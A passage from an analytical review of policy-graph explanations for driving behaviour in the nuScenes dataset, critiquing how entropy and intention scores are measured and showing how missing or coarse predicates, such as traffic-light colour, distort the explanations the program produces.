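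The curve also gives 0.1 as the best threshold for D1b and D2b. At that value, the program could attribute an intention to a car that the car fails to carry out nine times out of ten. Montese warned about unreliable explanations when an earlier version of the graphs gave the same threshold. For the detailed analysis, Montese uses 0.5.

D0b therefore has the better entropy results and D2b the better intention scores. Montese recommends D0b for predicting actions and states, D2b for capturing intentions, and either D1b or D2b for doing both well. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest using both kinds of measure but relying more on intentions as the graph matures, because a poor first list of desires could favour an unsuitable discretiser. This is sensible in principle, but the differences in entropy are too small to justify choosing D0b.

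### Where the improvement came from

The intention scores depend on the list of desires as much as on the predicates. Three sets of results for eleven predicates with four speed levels, all from the same 830 scenes, show how much:

| | Montese, early stage (D1b) | Montese, final stage (D1b) | Montese and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any intention attributed | about 32% | 80.9% | 75.7% |
| Expected intention | 84% | 95.2% | 92.0% |
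| Unsafe intention attributed | not tested | 1.4% | 6.2% |
| Expected unsafe intention | not tested | 82.5% | 85.9% |

Between the early and final stages, Montese added a distance limit to the predicates for pedestrians and objects and, at the same time, replaced the original six desires with a much longer list. The original desires covered stopping at lights, signs and crosswalks, avoiding obstacles, changing lanes and turning. They did not include lane keeping, which is what the cars do most of the time, but the new list did.

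Montese did not test the changes separately, but most of the increase must come from the new desires, because the definition of lane keeping uses only Velocity, Steering, LanePosition and NextIntersection, none of which the distance limit affected. The redefined predicates also did not make the actions easier to predict. D1b's action entropy rose slightly between the stages, from 1.30 to 1.34 bits. Total entropy rose for all four discretisers that existed at both stages (from 2.32 to 2.60 for D0a), so the redesign made the graphs worse if entropy is the only measure.

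The distance limit was a sensible change, but the rise from 32 to 81 percent is poor evidence that the predicates improved. An analyst could find out whether they did by scoring the old predicates with the new desires and the new predicates with the old desires.

Montese and colleagues' 2025 results have lower overall scores and a much higher share of unsafe intentions than the thesis. The difference comes from changed definitions, since the recordings are the same. In the thesis, the unsafe desires at stop signs apply only to a car that has already stopped and then pulls away too soon, which is very rare. The 2025 desire Ignore Stop Sign applies to any car moving near a stop sign, and the car fulfils it by doing anything except braking or stopping. Even a driver who approaches at a steady speed for half a second before braking fulfils it. This desire alone reaches 3.2 percent, more than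 twice the thesis's figure for all unsafe desires combined. The change in the distance limit for pedestrians, probably from 12 to 18 metres, may also have contributed.

The 2025 list also omits the desire to wait at a traffic light, which the thesis included. Cars fulfil that desire in almost every frame they spend stopped at a light, so its absence probably explains part of the fall from 80.9 to 75.7 percent.

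### What a high intention score can hide

Adding a desire can never lower the attributed share, because any state that already had an intention keeps it. An analyst could even define a desire that covers every state and that any action fulfils. Both scores would then be 100 percent, but the desire would not explain why the car took one action rather than another.

Lane keeping is closer to this extreme than it sounds. The desire applies when the car is moving along its lane with the steering wheel straight and is not about to turn at the next intersection. Going straight, accelerating and braking all fulfil it, so a car that brakes hard for a child counts as keeping its lane if the driver doesn't turn the wheel much. The desire fails only if the next action is a turn or Idle. Since the steering wheel seldom moves far in half a second, the car fulfils the desire almost automatically. Lane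 keeping accounts for most of the attributed time, so the 95 percent "reliability" mainly reflects how slowly steering changes.

The expected intention probability is also always above C, because it averages only states whose intention value is above C. With C = 0.5, scores can range only from just over 50 percent to 100 percent, so 84 percent is about two thirds of the way up that range.

Small samples raise the scores further. Suppose a driver fulfils a desire 40 percent of the time in some state, and the log contains three visits. The driver has a 35 percent chance of fulfilling it in at least two of them, which would give an estimate of 67 or 100 percent. The program would then attribute an intention where it shouldn't and add an inflated value to the average. Detailed discretisers have more of these rarely visited states, which gives them an advantage.

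An agent can also have high reliability without any purpose. In Overcooked, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found that even the random agent had a high expected intention probability, because in a few states random actions eventually fulfil a desire. Its low attributed share gave it away, since in one layout it was in such states less than 0.1 percent of the time. The attributed share would be a weaker safeguard in driving, where a desire as broad as lane keeping covers much of the log.

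The stop-sign results show how far the scores can drift from the ordinary meaning of intention. Approach Stop Sign and Ignore Stop Sign cover the same states and require opposite actions, yet their expected intention probabilities are 83.6 and 90.2 percent. This is possible because the intention value counts later fulfilment. Suppose a car near a stop sign brakes in half of all steps, and after each step has an 80 percent chance of still being in the same state. The intention value for braking is then

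I = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 × I = 0.83

The value for not braking is the same. At C = 0.5 the program would report that the car intends to stop at the sign and also intends to ignore it.

### The only test on new scenes

All the scores so far come from the same data used to build the graphs. The only test on other scenes is the one described earlier, with a D0b graph built from clear daytime driving. The measure used in that test, trajectory likelihood, has one score for actions and another for the states that followed, and lower is better for both.

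To compare these scores with entropy, we have to convert them to bits per step. The conversion below assumes natural logarithms and 39.2 steps per scene, the average for the dataset.

| Test scenes | Number | Action score per scene | Next-state score per scene | Action bits per step | Next-state bits per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 58 | 77.82 | 54.55 | 2.86 | 2.01 |
| Rain | 171 | 68.40 | 63.62 | 2.52 | 2.34 |
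| Night | 99 | 76.11 | 51.43 | 2.80 | 1.89 |
| Rain at night | 16 | 71.79 | 52.77 | 2.64 | 1.94 |

On the data that built it, D0b has an action entropy of 1.48 bits. On new clear-day scenes, predicting the action costs 2.86 bits, much closer to the 3.32 bits of guessing uniformly among the ten actions. The total is 4.87 bits, compared with 2.58. (The entropy figures come from a graph of all 830 scenes, so the comparison is not exact.)

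Much of the gap could come from a few unseen actions, because each one adds so many bits at Montese's suggested probability of 0.00001. If all the other steps took as many bits as they did on the original data, between three and four unseen actions per scene would explain the whole gap. The result depends heavily on this arbitrary probability, and raising it to 0.001 would lower the result to about 2.25 bits per step. If the thesis used base-2 logarithms, the result would be 1.99 bits, still a third above the in-sample figure.

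A useful baseline would ignore the state and predict actions from their overall frequencies alone. It would need less than 3.32 bits, because the ten actions are not equally common. It might even need less than 2.86, in which case the eight predicates, used without smoothing, would predict new driving worse than no predicates at all.

Montese tests whether a graph built in good visibility still works in poor visibility, and concludes that it does because the scores are similar across conditions. However, a low score can also mean that the driving was easier to predict, and Montese suggests that clear days have more varied traffic. Comparing each score with that of a graph built from other scenes in the same conditions would separate the two explanations. The test covers only D0b, so it provides no evidence about which discretiser is best.

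### Letting the graph make the decisions

A more demanding test is to build a surrogate agent that looks up its current state in the policy graph and chooses an action according to the probabilities recorded there. If the predicates leave out something the original agent depends on, the surrogate should perform worse. *Policy graphs in action*, which demonstrates the method in two environments, treats the explanations as validated if the two agents behave very similarly.

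The most revealing results come from an Overcooked layout called Random 0. Two cooks stand in separate parts of the kitchen, and one has to pass onions and dishes to the other over a counter. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested four discretisers on an agent trained to work with an imitation of a human player. The discretisers differ only in what they include about the partner:

| Information about the partner | Total entropy | Action entropy | Surrogate's reward minus original's |
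|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.17 | 1.70 | −107.99 |
| What the partner is holding | 2.25 | 1.57 | −107.99 |
| Where the partner is | 2.44 | 1.65 | +0.61 |
| Both | 2.40 | 1.49 | +8.61 |

The original pair earned 107.99 on average, so the first two surrogates must have earned nothing. (The paper's formula subtracts in the opposite order, but the numbers only make sense with this sign.) A surrogate given its partner's position did as well as the original.

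Entropy would not have revealed this. The discretiser with no information about the partner has the lowest total entropy, yet its surrogate failed completely. Predicates for what the partner is holding rank above those for where the partner is on action entropy, although only the latter produced a working surrogate. The intention curves for this layout also hardly differ, which Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues did not expect given the rewards. They consider the relationship between entropy and reward inconclusive, because the surrogate's performance in other layouts varied without a clear pattern.

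Likelihood can also be misleading. In the experiments by Domènech i Vila and colleagues, the smallest set of predicates had the best likelihood in all five layouts, including Random 0, where surrogates did well only when the predicates included the partner's position. Their likelihood score includes the probability of the next state, which is easier to predict when the description is simple.

A surrogate's reward is also an imperfect measure. In two layouts, surrogates that always took the most probable action earned more than the original agents, so they cannot have been faithful copies. In another layout, such surrogates failed, while those that kept the full range of actions almost matched the original agent. Domènech i Vila and colleagues therefore recommend the stochastic graph, which keeps the full range of actions, for explanations.

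Two agents can succeed equally often but behave differently. The Cartpole surrogate kept the pole upright about as often as the original network, but the correlation between the two agents' average cart movements was only 0.26, and between their pole movements it was 0.55. The surrogate seems to have solved the problem with somewhat different moves, so an explanation of a single move could be wrong even when the success rates agree.

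### What a fair comparison would need

The easiest improvement would be to test all six discretisers on scenes that were not used to build the graphs. An analyst could divide the recordings into ten groups, build each graph from nine of them and test it on the tenth, repeating this until every group has been used for testing. Scenes from the same drive should stay in the same group because they are not independent. All six graphs should use the same smoothing rule for unseen states and actions, so that the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary penalty.

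The main score should measure how well each graph predicts the action, because the ten actions are the same for every discretiser. If the next state matters too, all six graphs could be given the same task of predicting the next D0a state, since every more detailed state belongs to exactly one D0a state. One baseline would be the overall action frequencies. Another would be repeating the previous action, which is probably hard to beat because a car's movement changes little in half a second.

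Averages should be reported alongside separate results for the situations people care about, such as a pedestrian or a stop sign ahead. The analyst should use the original annotations to select these moments, rather than the predicates under test, because D0a and D0b lack PedestrianNearby.

For intentions, the analyst should fix the list of desires in advance, use the same list for every discretiser, and report lane keeping separately. The analyst could then check the intention values against what happened. If the graph gives a value of 0.8 at 500 moments in new scenes, the car should go on to fulfil the desire in about 400 of them. The check and the intention values would need the same time limit, for example five seconds, and the check would have to leave out moments too close to the end of a recording.

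A driving surrogate would need a simulator such as CARLA, because the other road users in a recording cannot react to what the surrogate does. The program would have to compute the predicates as it drives, take NextIntersection from a planned route, and turn a broad label such as Brake into a definite deceleration. The comparison with human drivers could use collisions, speeds near crosswalks and the share of pedestrians the car stops for. D0b has the lowest total entropy of the six, but a D0b surrogate would probably do badly on the last measure, because none of its predicates records pedestrians and it would stop for them only by coincidence.

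## What can an explanation not say when a descriptor is missing or too coarse?

The D0b graph has no predicate for pedestrians, so it can never identify a pedestrian as the reason for braking. If a car brakes for someone on a crosswalk, the program must either label the braking unintentional or attribute it to something that has a predicate, such as the crosswalk. Giving the wrong reason is worse than giving none, because it sounds plausible and the reader has no sign that anything is missing.

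### The colour of the traffic light

The nuScenes map doesn't include traffic-light colours, so Montese had to define the traffic-light desires without them. One desire applies when the car is near a light and moving faster than 4.1 metres per second, and braking fulfils it. Drivers braked in 32.7 percent of those frames. Another applies when the car is stationary near a light, and drivers stayed idle 97.5 percent of the time in that situation.

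These figures make slowing down for a light look optional and waiting at one almost compulsory because, as Montese recognises, the light's colour is missing. If drivers never braked at a green light, 32.7 percent could mean that about a third of the lights were red and drivers braked in every red-light frame, or that half were red and drivers braked in only 65 percent of those frames. The graph fits both cases, so an auditor could not use it to find out whether anyone ran a red light.

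Cars seldom stand at a green light, so Velocity = Stopped largely substitutes for the light's colour, and the waiting desire scores well. But this makes the explanation nearly circular: the car is waiting because it has stopped at a light. The graph also doesn't show why the car eventually leaves, so its departure looks like chance.

In the 2025 paper, Montese and colleagues treat every light as red and report that cars fulfil the intention to slow down or stop 83.6 percent of the time. They give the same percentage for stop signs and for pedestrians at crosswalks, which may be a copying error. The figure is much higher than 32.7 percent partly because expected intention probabilities count later braking and leave out states below the commitment threshold. The light's colour is still missing, but readers are less likely to notice that from the higher score.

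### People and objects that share a value

PedestrianNearby = Yes can mean a child crossing the road, a worker repairing it or a police officer waving cars through. In the thesis it could also mean someone on the pavement, and Montese suspected that such people explained many of the cases in which drivers did not slow down. The 2025 version ignores anyone outside the drivable area, which excludes most of these people but also leaves out the reason when a driver slows down for someone waiting at the kerb.

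Montese and colleagues attribute the intention to let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk 1.0 percent of the time, and expect it to go unfulfilled in 16.4 percent of those cases. They think it unlikely that anyone was run over. They suggest that the drivers steered around the pedestrian, ignored one in another lane, or passed a construction worker or an officer directing traffic, and they propose adding values to PedestrianNearby. Construction workers are only about 4 percent of the boxes around people in nuScenes, but they work in the road, so they probably make up a much larger share of the people who count toward this predicate.

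Merged values can also make drivers look reckless. Ignore Peds (high), the unsafe desire to drive past pedestrians at medium or high speed without braking, has an expected intention probability of 85.5 percent. Montese and colleagues write that drivers' intentions to ignore pedestrians are "dangerously fulfilled in most cases". A driver who obeys an officer's signal to keep moving would also fulfil this desire, and an insurer could not distinguish that driver from a reckless one by reading the output.

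ObjectsNearby also fails to distinguish cars from traffic cones. In the thesis, drivers who had to yield while turning slowed down or stopped in 66.3 percent of frames with an object ahead, compared with 87.4 percent of frames with a pedestrian ahead. Montese suggests that the predicate is too broad. Drivers don't yield to cones, but the program counts a turn past one as a failure to yield. If drivers always yielded to vehicles and never to cones, the rate would be 66.3 percent if about a third of the objects were cones.

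### No memory of the wait

Without the IdleTime predicate, a car that has just stopped at a stop sign has the same description as one that has waited for five seconds. Adding it raised the share of frames in which drivers at a stop sign with a clear road set off from 25.6 to 35.5 percent, which Montese still considered low. Drivers kept waiting in 61 percent of the frames, although the road ahead was apparently clear. Montese tested whether traffic lights, crosswalks or longer waits made a difference, found no effect, and suggested that the drivers were waiting for cross traffic that the predicates do not capture.

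That may be right, but there may be little to explain. The frames are half a second apart, so 35.5 percent means one departure for every 2.8 frames, or 1.4 seconds of waiting after the first moment. A driver who spends 1.4 seconds looking both ways is hardly hesitating. The percentage looks low because the program checks for a departure twice a second.

Overtaking also depends on the past, since the driver has to return to the original lane. Montese considered including a desire to overtake but left it out, because a set of states and a set of actions cannot express that return. The program would report overtaking as two separate lane changes.

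### Scene 1084

Montese and colleagues use one recording, scene 1084, to show how the program answers questions. The ego vehicle joins a main road from a side lane and then starts to move into the middle-left lane. When it has almost finished, another car cuts in from the far-left lane without signalling. The ego vehicle brakes almost to a stop. The other car also slows down and pauses its merge, and the ego vehicle then completes its lane change and drives straight on.

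They question the program about two frames, one before the car cuts in and one three seconds later, when the ego vehicle has almost stopped:

| | Frame 14 | Frame 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | High | Low |
| Steering | Forward | Forward |
| LanePosition | Aligned | Centre |
| ObjectsNearby | Yes | Yes |
| Pedestrians, two-wheelers or signs nearby | None | None |
| Attributed intention | Lane keeping (0.993) | Lane change to the right (0.589) |

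At frame 20, the program's plan for the lane change is to accelerate and turn right, which would raise the intention value to 1, but the driver braked. The program's explanation for braking is that it furthers a lane change to the left, because it has a 0.2 probability of raising that intention by 0.008. For accelerating to the right, the program gives a 0.2 probability of an increase of 0.411. A passenger who asked why the car had braked so hard would therefore learn that it was changing lanes, and that another action would have furthered a lane change much more.

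Montese and colleagues say the immediate cause is that none of their thirteen desires covers avoiding an obstacle or braking in an emergency. They plan to add more desires. The thesis did have desires for avoiding objects, but they would not have helped here because only steering away fulfilled them, and only for a car aligned with its lane.

A new desire would not be enough, because the description barely records the cut-in. ObjectsNearby was already Yes at frame 14 and still Yes at frame 20. The predicates that changed, Velocity and LanePosition, describe the ego vehicle's own movement. An analyst could define collision avoidance as braking with an object ahead, but then slowing gently in a queue would get the same explanation. An explanation could include the cut-in only if the program had a descriptor for a vehicle entering the lane.

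The lane change to the right is also doubtful. Montese and colleagues note that the intention to move left rises first and the intention to move right then overtakes it, which they consider a likely response to the other car. An ordinary lane change to the left could produce the same sequence, because the driver steers left to leave the old lane and then right to line up with the new one, often while the car still overlaps the divider. The desire to change lanes to the right applies when a moving car is on a divider with Steering = Right.

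In a 2026 outline of further research, Montese describes a very similar cut-in, but there the example answer is that the vehicle stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions. The outline gives no computed values for this answer, so it only illustrates what the method should produce. The example also shows how much an explanation depends on the analyst, since it gives the same braking a different purpose once someone adds collision avoidance to the list.

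### A missing line on the map

Scene 1084 contains a second error. The recording shows the driver starting to move left soon after joining the main road, but the program identifies the lane change only later. Montese and colleagues traced the delay to the missing stretch of lane divider mentioned earlier. Without that stretch, the discretiser could not detect that the car was crossing a line.

The error was not visible in the intention values, and it may even have produced the 0.993 for lane keeping at frame 14. Montese and colleagues noticed it by comparing the values with the actual scene. Caesar and colleagues describe the maps as highly accurate and report that they could locate the car to within 10 centimetres, but knowing the car's position precisely does not help where the map lacks the line.

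### No stop signs at night

Some explanations are impossible because the recordings contain no examples. Montese first defined the desire to yield as applying only to yield signs, and found that the car was never in a position to fulfil it, since no node has StopAreaNearby = Yield. Missing data may not be the reason, because the thesis illustrates one frame with that value, from scene 61. Either the code changed between the illustration and the graph, or the graph is missing a state it should contain.

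Stop signs are common enough by day but disappear at night. Montese and colleagues compared the two stop-sign desires in their separate graphs for different conditions, at a commitment threshold of 0.5:

| | Day | Night | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach Stop Sign, attributed | 2.6% | 0 | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Approach Stop Sign, expected | 83.6% | 0 | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| Ignore Stop Sign, attributed | 3.6% | 0 | 3.2% | 3.3% |
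| Ignore Stop Sign, expected | 90.1% | 0 | 90.1% | 89.5% |

They offer three possible explanations: the vehicle's visual system has limitations, the sign labels contain errors, or the night recordings come from areas without stop signs. In the thesis, Montese advises developers to check whether the visual system can detect stop signs in poor visibility.

The discretiser reads StopAreaNearby from the map, which is the same day and night, and not from a camera, so the visual system cannot be the cause. Montese and colleagues could also conclude more from the two zeros. The two desires cover the same states and require opposite actions, so in any such state one of them must have a probability of at least 0.5, and the program would attribute at least one intention. Since it attributes neither, the night recordings must contain no moving car near a mapped stop sign, except perhaps in a single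 frame lost in rounding.

That leaves the places where the cars drove at night, or errors in the map of those places. *DualCross* (2023), a study of how camera-based perception adapts to new conditions, counts 467 annotated scenes in Boston and 383 in Singapore. *PreSight* (2024), which uses data from earlier drives to improve perception, has 34 night scenes in its test set, all from the Singapore districts of One North and Holland Village, and another 32 from Holland Village in its training set. At least 66 of the 99 night scenes are therefore from Singapore, compared with about 45 if night scenes were divided in proportion to each city's scenes. At least 32, or nearly a third, are from Holland Village, which makes up 10 percent of the whole dataset according to Caesar and colleagues. The other 33 come from Boston's Seaport or the Singapore district of Queenstown, but *PreSight* does not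 give the split.

A comparison of night with day in nuScenes is thus partly a comparison of different streets, so the choice of recording locations is the most likely explanation. Anyone with the maps could test this by counting the stop signs along the night routes.

The same problem affects Montese's other findings about visibility. Drivers fulfilled the intention to slow down for a traffic light more often at night, and Montese suggests that lights may flash at night and work like stop signs. This explanation depends on lights in Singapore working that way, and it can't be tested with the graph, which lacks light colours. In rain, the program never attributed the intention to slow down from medium or high speed for pedestrians at a crosswalk. Montese concludes that drivers are more cautious in bad weather, but the result would be the same if fewer people were out walking.

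### What a low score can reveal

Montese looked for gaps by checking how often drivers performed the desired action when they had the chance. A low percentage prompted a closer look, which is how Montese came to narrow the predicates for pedestrians and objects and to add IdleTime. The thesis names three possible causes of a low percentage: unsuitable predicates, a badly defined desire, or outside factors that prevent the driver from acting. The percentage itself does not show which one applies, and the evidence often allows another explanation besides the one Montese prefers:

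| Situation and desired action | Score | Montese's explanation | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light, medium or high speed: brake | 32.7% | Light colour is missing | Cars that braked early are already in the Low speed band |
| Stop sign, moving: brake or stop | 45.2% | Drivers make rolling stops | Drivers brake for only part of the approach |
| Turn with an object ahead: slow down or stop | 66.3% | ObjectsNearby is too broad | The object is a car that is already moving away |
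| Stop sign, clear road: set off | 35.5% | Unrecorded cross traffic | Drivers take a normal 1.4 seconds to look |

Montese blames the drivers for the stop-sign score and the data for the traffic-light score, but nothing in the two scores justifies treating them differently.

The reason is that a score for a coarse state is an average. If z is a missing descriptor, such as the colour of the light, then

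P(a|s) = Σ P(z|s) · P(a|s,z)

where the sum runs over the values of z. Many combinations of terms give the same total. A score of 50 percent may come from drivers who always brake at red and never at green, or from drivers who pay no attention to the colour and brake half the time. Intention values are harder still to interpret because, as Montese points out in 2026, they also depend on how the surroundings respond.

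To test a suspected gap, an analyst can add the descriptor and check on new scenes whether drivers act differently depending on its value. This should be possible for light colour, because the OpenLane-V2 annotations cover nuScenes. If drivers brake in nearly all red-light frames and few green-light ones, the colour explains the 32.7 percent. The test cannot reveal a cause that nobody has thought of or recorded, such as a pedestrian's glance.

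High scores can also hide gaps, as the 0.993 for lane keeping shows. If 95 percent of the people in some state are crossing and 5 percent are officers waving cars through, a driver who always responds correctly scores 95 percent, and the correct responses to the officers look like carelessness.

### Same description, same explanation

All these failures follow from how the program works. Let φ be the discretiser, which turns a full scene x into a discrete state φ(x). The program sees only that state and the action a, so its explanation is some function E(φ(x), a). For two scenes x₁ and x₂ with the same action, it follows that

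if φ(x₁) = φ(x₂), then E(φ(x₁), a) = E(φ(x₂), a)

If one driver braked because a car cut in and another because a queue was forming, but both scenes map to the same state, the program must give the same reason for both. At least one of the explanations is then wrong, unless the reason is broad enough to cover both cases.

Suppose that 60 percent of the braking in some state is for red lights and 40 percent is for vehicles cutting in, but the descriptors don't distinguish the two. A program that always names one of these reasons will be wrong at least 40 percent of the time. It could list both with their frequencies only if someone had recorded the difference. Neither more driving data nor a better algorithm for finding intentions would help, because more data would only make the average for the state more precise, and the algorithm would start from the same state.

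A missing descriptor can also make an explanation attribute a decision to the wrong descriptor. Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk 100 times, braking for a red light 60 times and driving through on green 40 times. Without any information about lights, the program produces the rule "I brake when a crosswalk is ahead", because the car usually brakes in that state. The rule fits the data, but a pedestrian who relied on it at a crosswalk without lights could be in danger.

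The argument applies to any explanation that depends only on a simplified description, including one a person writes from an accident form. Not every omission matters, however. Two scenes that differ only in the colour of a parked car should get the same explanation, and a description that distinguished them would waste data.

### Detecting that a word is missing

In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) developed a program that explains decisions in the user's own vocabulary and can report when that vocabulary is too small. The user supplies a list of concepts, and a trained classifier for each one detects whether it is present in a given state. The user then proposes an alternative to the agent's plan, and the program explains why the alternative would fail or have a higher cost than the agent's plan.

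Their main example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to jump over a skull to reach a key. If the user asks why the agent doesn't walk left, the program outputs the explanation that walking left requires there to be no skull on the left. To find this explanation, it first lists every concept that is absent from the state where the action fails, since any of them might be a necessary condition. It then samples nearby states where the action works and removes any concept that is absent from one of them, since that concept cannot be necessary. If the list becomes empty, no available concept explains the failure, and the program signals that the vocabulary is incomplete.

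A driving version could detect that a descriptor is missing, but not that the missing descriptor is light colour. Suppose the vocabulary covers traffic lights, crosswalks and pedestrians, with their negations, but not colour, and the program treats running a red light as a failed action. The user asks why the car did not drive on at a red light with an empty crosswalk. Once the program samples a green light at an empty crosswalk, it has two states with identical descriptions, but driving on works in only one of them. This rules out every candidate explanation, which shows that the vocabulary is incomplete.

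The program uses a similar search to explain why the user's plan has a higher cost. It adds concepts until they account for the higher cost, and reports that its vocabulary is incomplete if the full list is not enough. Because classifiers can make mistakes, the program in the published tests keeps a probability for each candidate condition and drops the condition only when its probability falls below 0.01.

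Sreedharan and colleagues tested the program on four failed plans in *Montezuma's Revenge* and on versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They collected 25 concepts from six students for one Sokoban version and 38 from seven students for another. The program found the right condition or cost every time. Its lowest confidence was 0.511, for a concept so common that its presence was weak evidence. The list included the necessary concept in every experiment, so the results confirm that the program can pick the right concept but do not test the warning about a missing one.

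In one user study, 19 of 20 students preferred an explanation of a failure to a plain statement of which action failed, and 16 of 20 preferred an explanation of costs to a plain statement of what each step cost. In another study, students played Sokoban and received an explanation after each forbidden move. The 23 who got explanations expressed in concepts took 43.8 seconds on average to solve the puzzle, compared with 134.2 seconds for 25 who saw highlighted areas of the picture.

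The warning can fail if the samples are poor. If every sampled state in which the car may drive on happens to have no crosswalk, "no crosswalk" stays on the list and the program gives it as the reason. The method also needs a simulator in which to try actions, but nuScenes contains only what the drivers did. A larger obstacle is that the method was developed for deterministic tasks, in which an action in a given state always has the same result. In such tasks, one contradiction proves that a concept is missing. Human drivers can act differently in identical situations, so two different actions in one node of a policy graph don't prove that a concept is missing.

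### A fixed list of 21 reasons

Another approach is to settle the list of reasons in advance. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that driving needs only a "finite universe of explanations", because few objects in a scene can force a driver to act. They built a dataset, BDD-OIA, from 22,924 five-second clips of busy streets. Paid online workers marked which of four actions were possible in each clip and chose reasons from a list of 21, such as "Traffic light is green", "Obstacle: person" and "Solid line on the left".

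This list includes the state of the traffic light, which is one of the things missing from the nuScenes graphs. For scene 1084, "Obstacle: car" would be available as a reason to stop. That is much better than a lane change, but the same reason would apply to a stationary queue. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that there are unusual cases, such as a broken tree limb in the road, and say developers can add them to the list as they arise, but someone would first have to notice the omission. "Obstacle: others" makes that easier because it marks cases that the named obstacles do not cover. Montese's predicates have no such value.

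Xu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict both actions and reasons from the last frame of each clip. Training on reasons as well as actions raised the F1 score for actions from 0.675 to 0.734. This score combines the share of the network's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds, and its maximum is 1. The largest gain was for left turns and lane changes, which had few examples. A limited vocabulary of reasons can therefore help a system learn to drive.

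The network predicted the reasons much less accurately, with a score of 0.422. The score falls to 0.208 when all 21 reasons count equally, so the network must have done badly on many of the rarer ones. The labels are also the judgements of people who watched the clips afterwards, and the drivers may have had other reasons.

Free text can express distinctions that the fixed list cannot. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses GPT-4V, a model that describes images in words, on the same dataset. For one decision to stop, the selected text describes a pedestrian crossing from left to right in front of the car, while the fixed list has only "Obstacle: person". But GPT-4V also produced a false description of a parked car, which the system had to filter out. A system that chooses from a fixed list can also choose wrongly, but it cannot name an object that isn't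 on the list.

Even a correct reason may have little to do with how the system reached its decision. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), a review that covers BDD-OIA and its successors, warns that decisions and explanations do not necessarily correlate. When Xu and colleagues removed the part of their network that examines individual objects and kept only the part that processes the whole scene, the score for reasons barely changed, from 0.422 to 0.419, although many of those reasons name a particular object.

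## Can the predicates come from data or from the vehicle's own planner?

Montese wrote the nuScenes predicates by hand. Writing predicates this way requires knowledge of driving and the dataset, and a driver or planner may not use some of what they describe. A program can instead group scenes by how the agent behaves in them, learn rules over symbols that someone supplies, or take concepts from inside the planner.

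### Splitting states until the agent treats them alike

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, lists 34 methods that imitate a trained agent's policy in a more readable form. Seventeen produce decision trees and nine produce graphs, including the policy graphs of Domènech i Vila and colleagues. Another of the nine comes from Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, APG Gen, chooses the nodes itself. It needs a log of transitions, yes-or-no features for each state, the agent's policy, and its value function V(s), which estimates the reward the agent will collect from state s onwards. It works as follows:

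1. Discard any transition whose action differs from the one the current policy would choose, and sort the rest into one set per action.
2. In each set, calculate the importance of every feature f: I_f = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀ p₁). Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the set in which the feature is absent and present, and q₀ and q₁ are the average values of V in those two parts.
3. Find the largest importance in any set, ignoring its sign. Split that set in two by that feature, and recalculate the importances in both halves.
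4. Repeat until no importance exceeds a threshold ε.
5. Turn each set into a node and count the transitions between nodes.

Suppose a car loses one point for every second until it arrives, and the log contains 100 braking steps. V averages −30 in the 20 steps with a pedestrian ahead and −20 in the other 80, so the importance of the pedestrian is 10 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 4. V averages −34 in the 4 steps with a cyclist ahead and −21.5 in the other 96. That difference is larger, 12.5 points, but cyclists are so rare that their importance is only 2.4. With a threshold of 3, the algorithm would split the set by pedestrians and might never split it by cyclists.

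The importance is at most half the expected change in value when the feature switches, because the square root is never more than one half, although Topin and Veloso describe it as the change itself. For the cyclist, the square root is about one fifth, so a threshold that looks strict can still leave large differences in value inside a node.

They tested the algorithm on PrereqWorld, an invented production task in which an agent makes items that require other items. With 15 items, there are 32,768 states. The algorithm correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93 percent of the time when its log covered 10 percent of the non-terminal states, and 98.7 percent at 80 percent coverage. In one smaller world, it produced a node for all states in which items 2 and 3 were present, where the agent always made item 1. Those two items were the ingredients of item 1. The number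 of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items in worlds with up to a billion states.

The algorithm would be much harder to apply to driving. The nuScenes log covers under 2 percent of D1b's possible states. Human drivers have no value function to read, although the algorithm accepts other measures, such as how often drivers brake soon afterwards. The algorithm's first step is a bigger obstacle because it assumes that the agent always takes the same action in the same state. Human drivers vary, so sorting by action would put identical scenes into different nodes, and until the driver acted, nobody could tell which node a new scene belonged to.

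### Clusters first, labels afterwards

*CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) uses predicates differently from Montese. It collects them from the user at the start, but groups the states without them, then uses them only to label the groups. It takes as input fewer than 500 steps of an agent's behaviour, which would be about four minutes of nuScenes driving.

The clustering algorithm, CLTree, scatters artificial points evenly through the space of measurements and trains a decision tree to separate them from the real ones. The cuts therefore fall around regions where real data is dense. CAPS also gives the tree each state's value and the agent's action, so that the agent is more likely to treat states in the same cluster alike. A deeper tree gives more and smaller clusters. CAPS picks the depth that minimises the sum of the error in the values that the graph implies, the average action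 entropy of the clusters, and a penalty α for each cluster. The result depends on the reward scale, since doubling all rewards would quadruple the error term and leave the other two unchanged.

The program then labels the clusters with the user's predicates. For a self-driving car, McCalmon and colleagues suggest "the car is moving fast" or "there is a stop sign", though they did not test CAPS on driving. A cluster's label includes each predicate that is true in more than a chosen share of the cluster's states. If that share were 70 percent, almost 30 percent of the scenes in a node labelled "pedestrian ahead" could have no pedestrian. In Montese's graph, the discretiser has marked every frame in such a node as having a pedestrian.

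The labels can also be unhelpful because the clusters need not match anything people have a word for. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023), the extended version of the work, includes a Cartpole label that begins "Pole is standing up and cart is either moving left or right" and goes on to place the cart on the left or in the middle. This label hardly narrows down the situation. A tree trained on driving might separate speeds at 5.37 metres per second because the log happened to contain few speeds near that value, and a passenger would learn nothing from the number. Montese's threshold of 4.1 at least comes from labels that people wrote.

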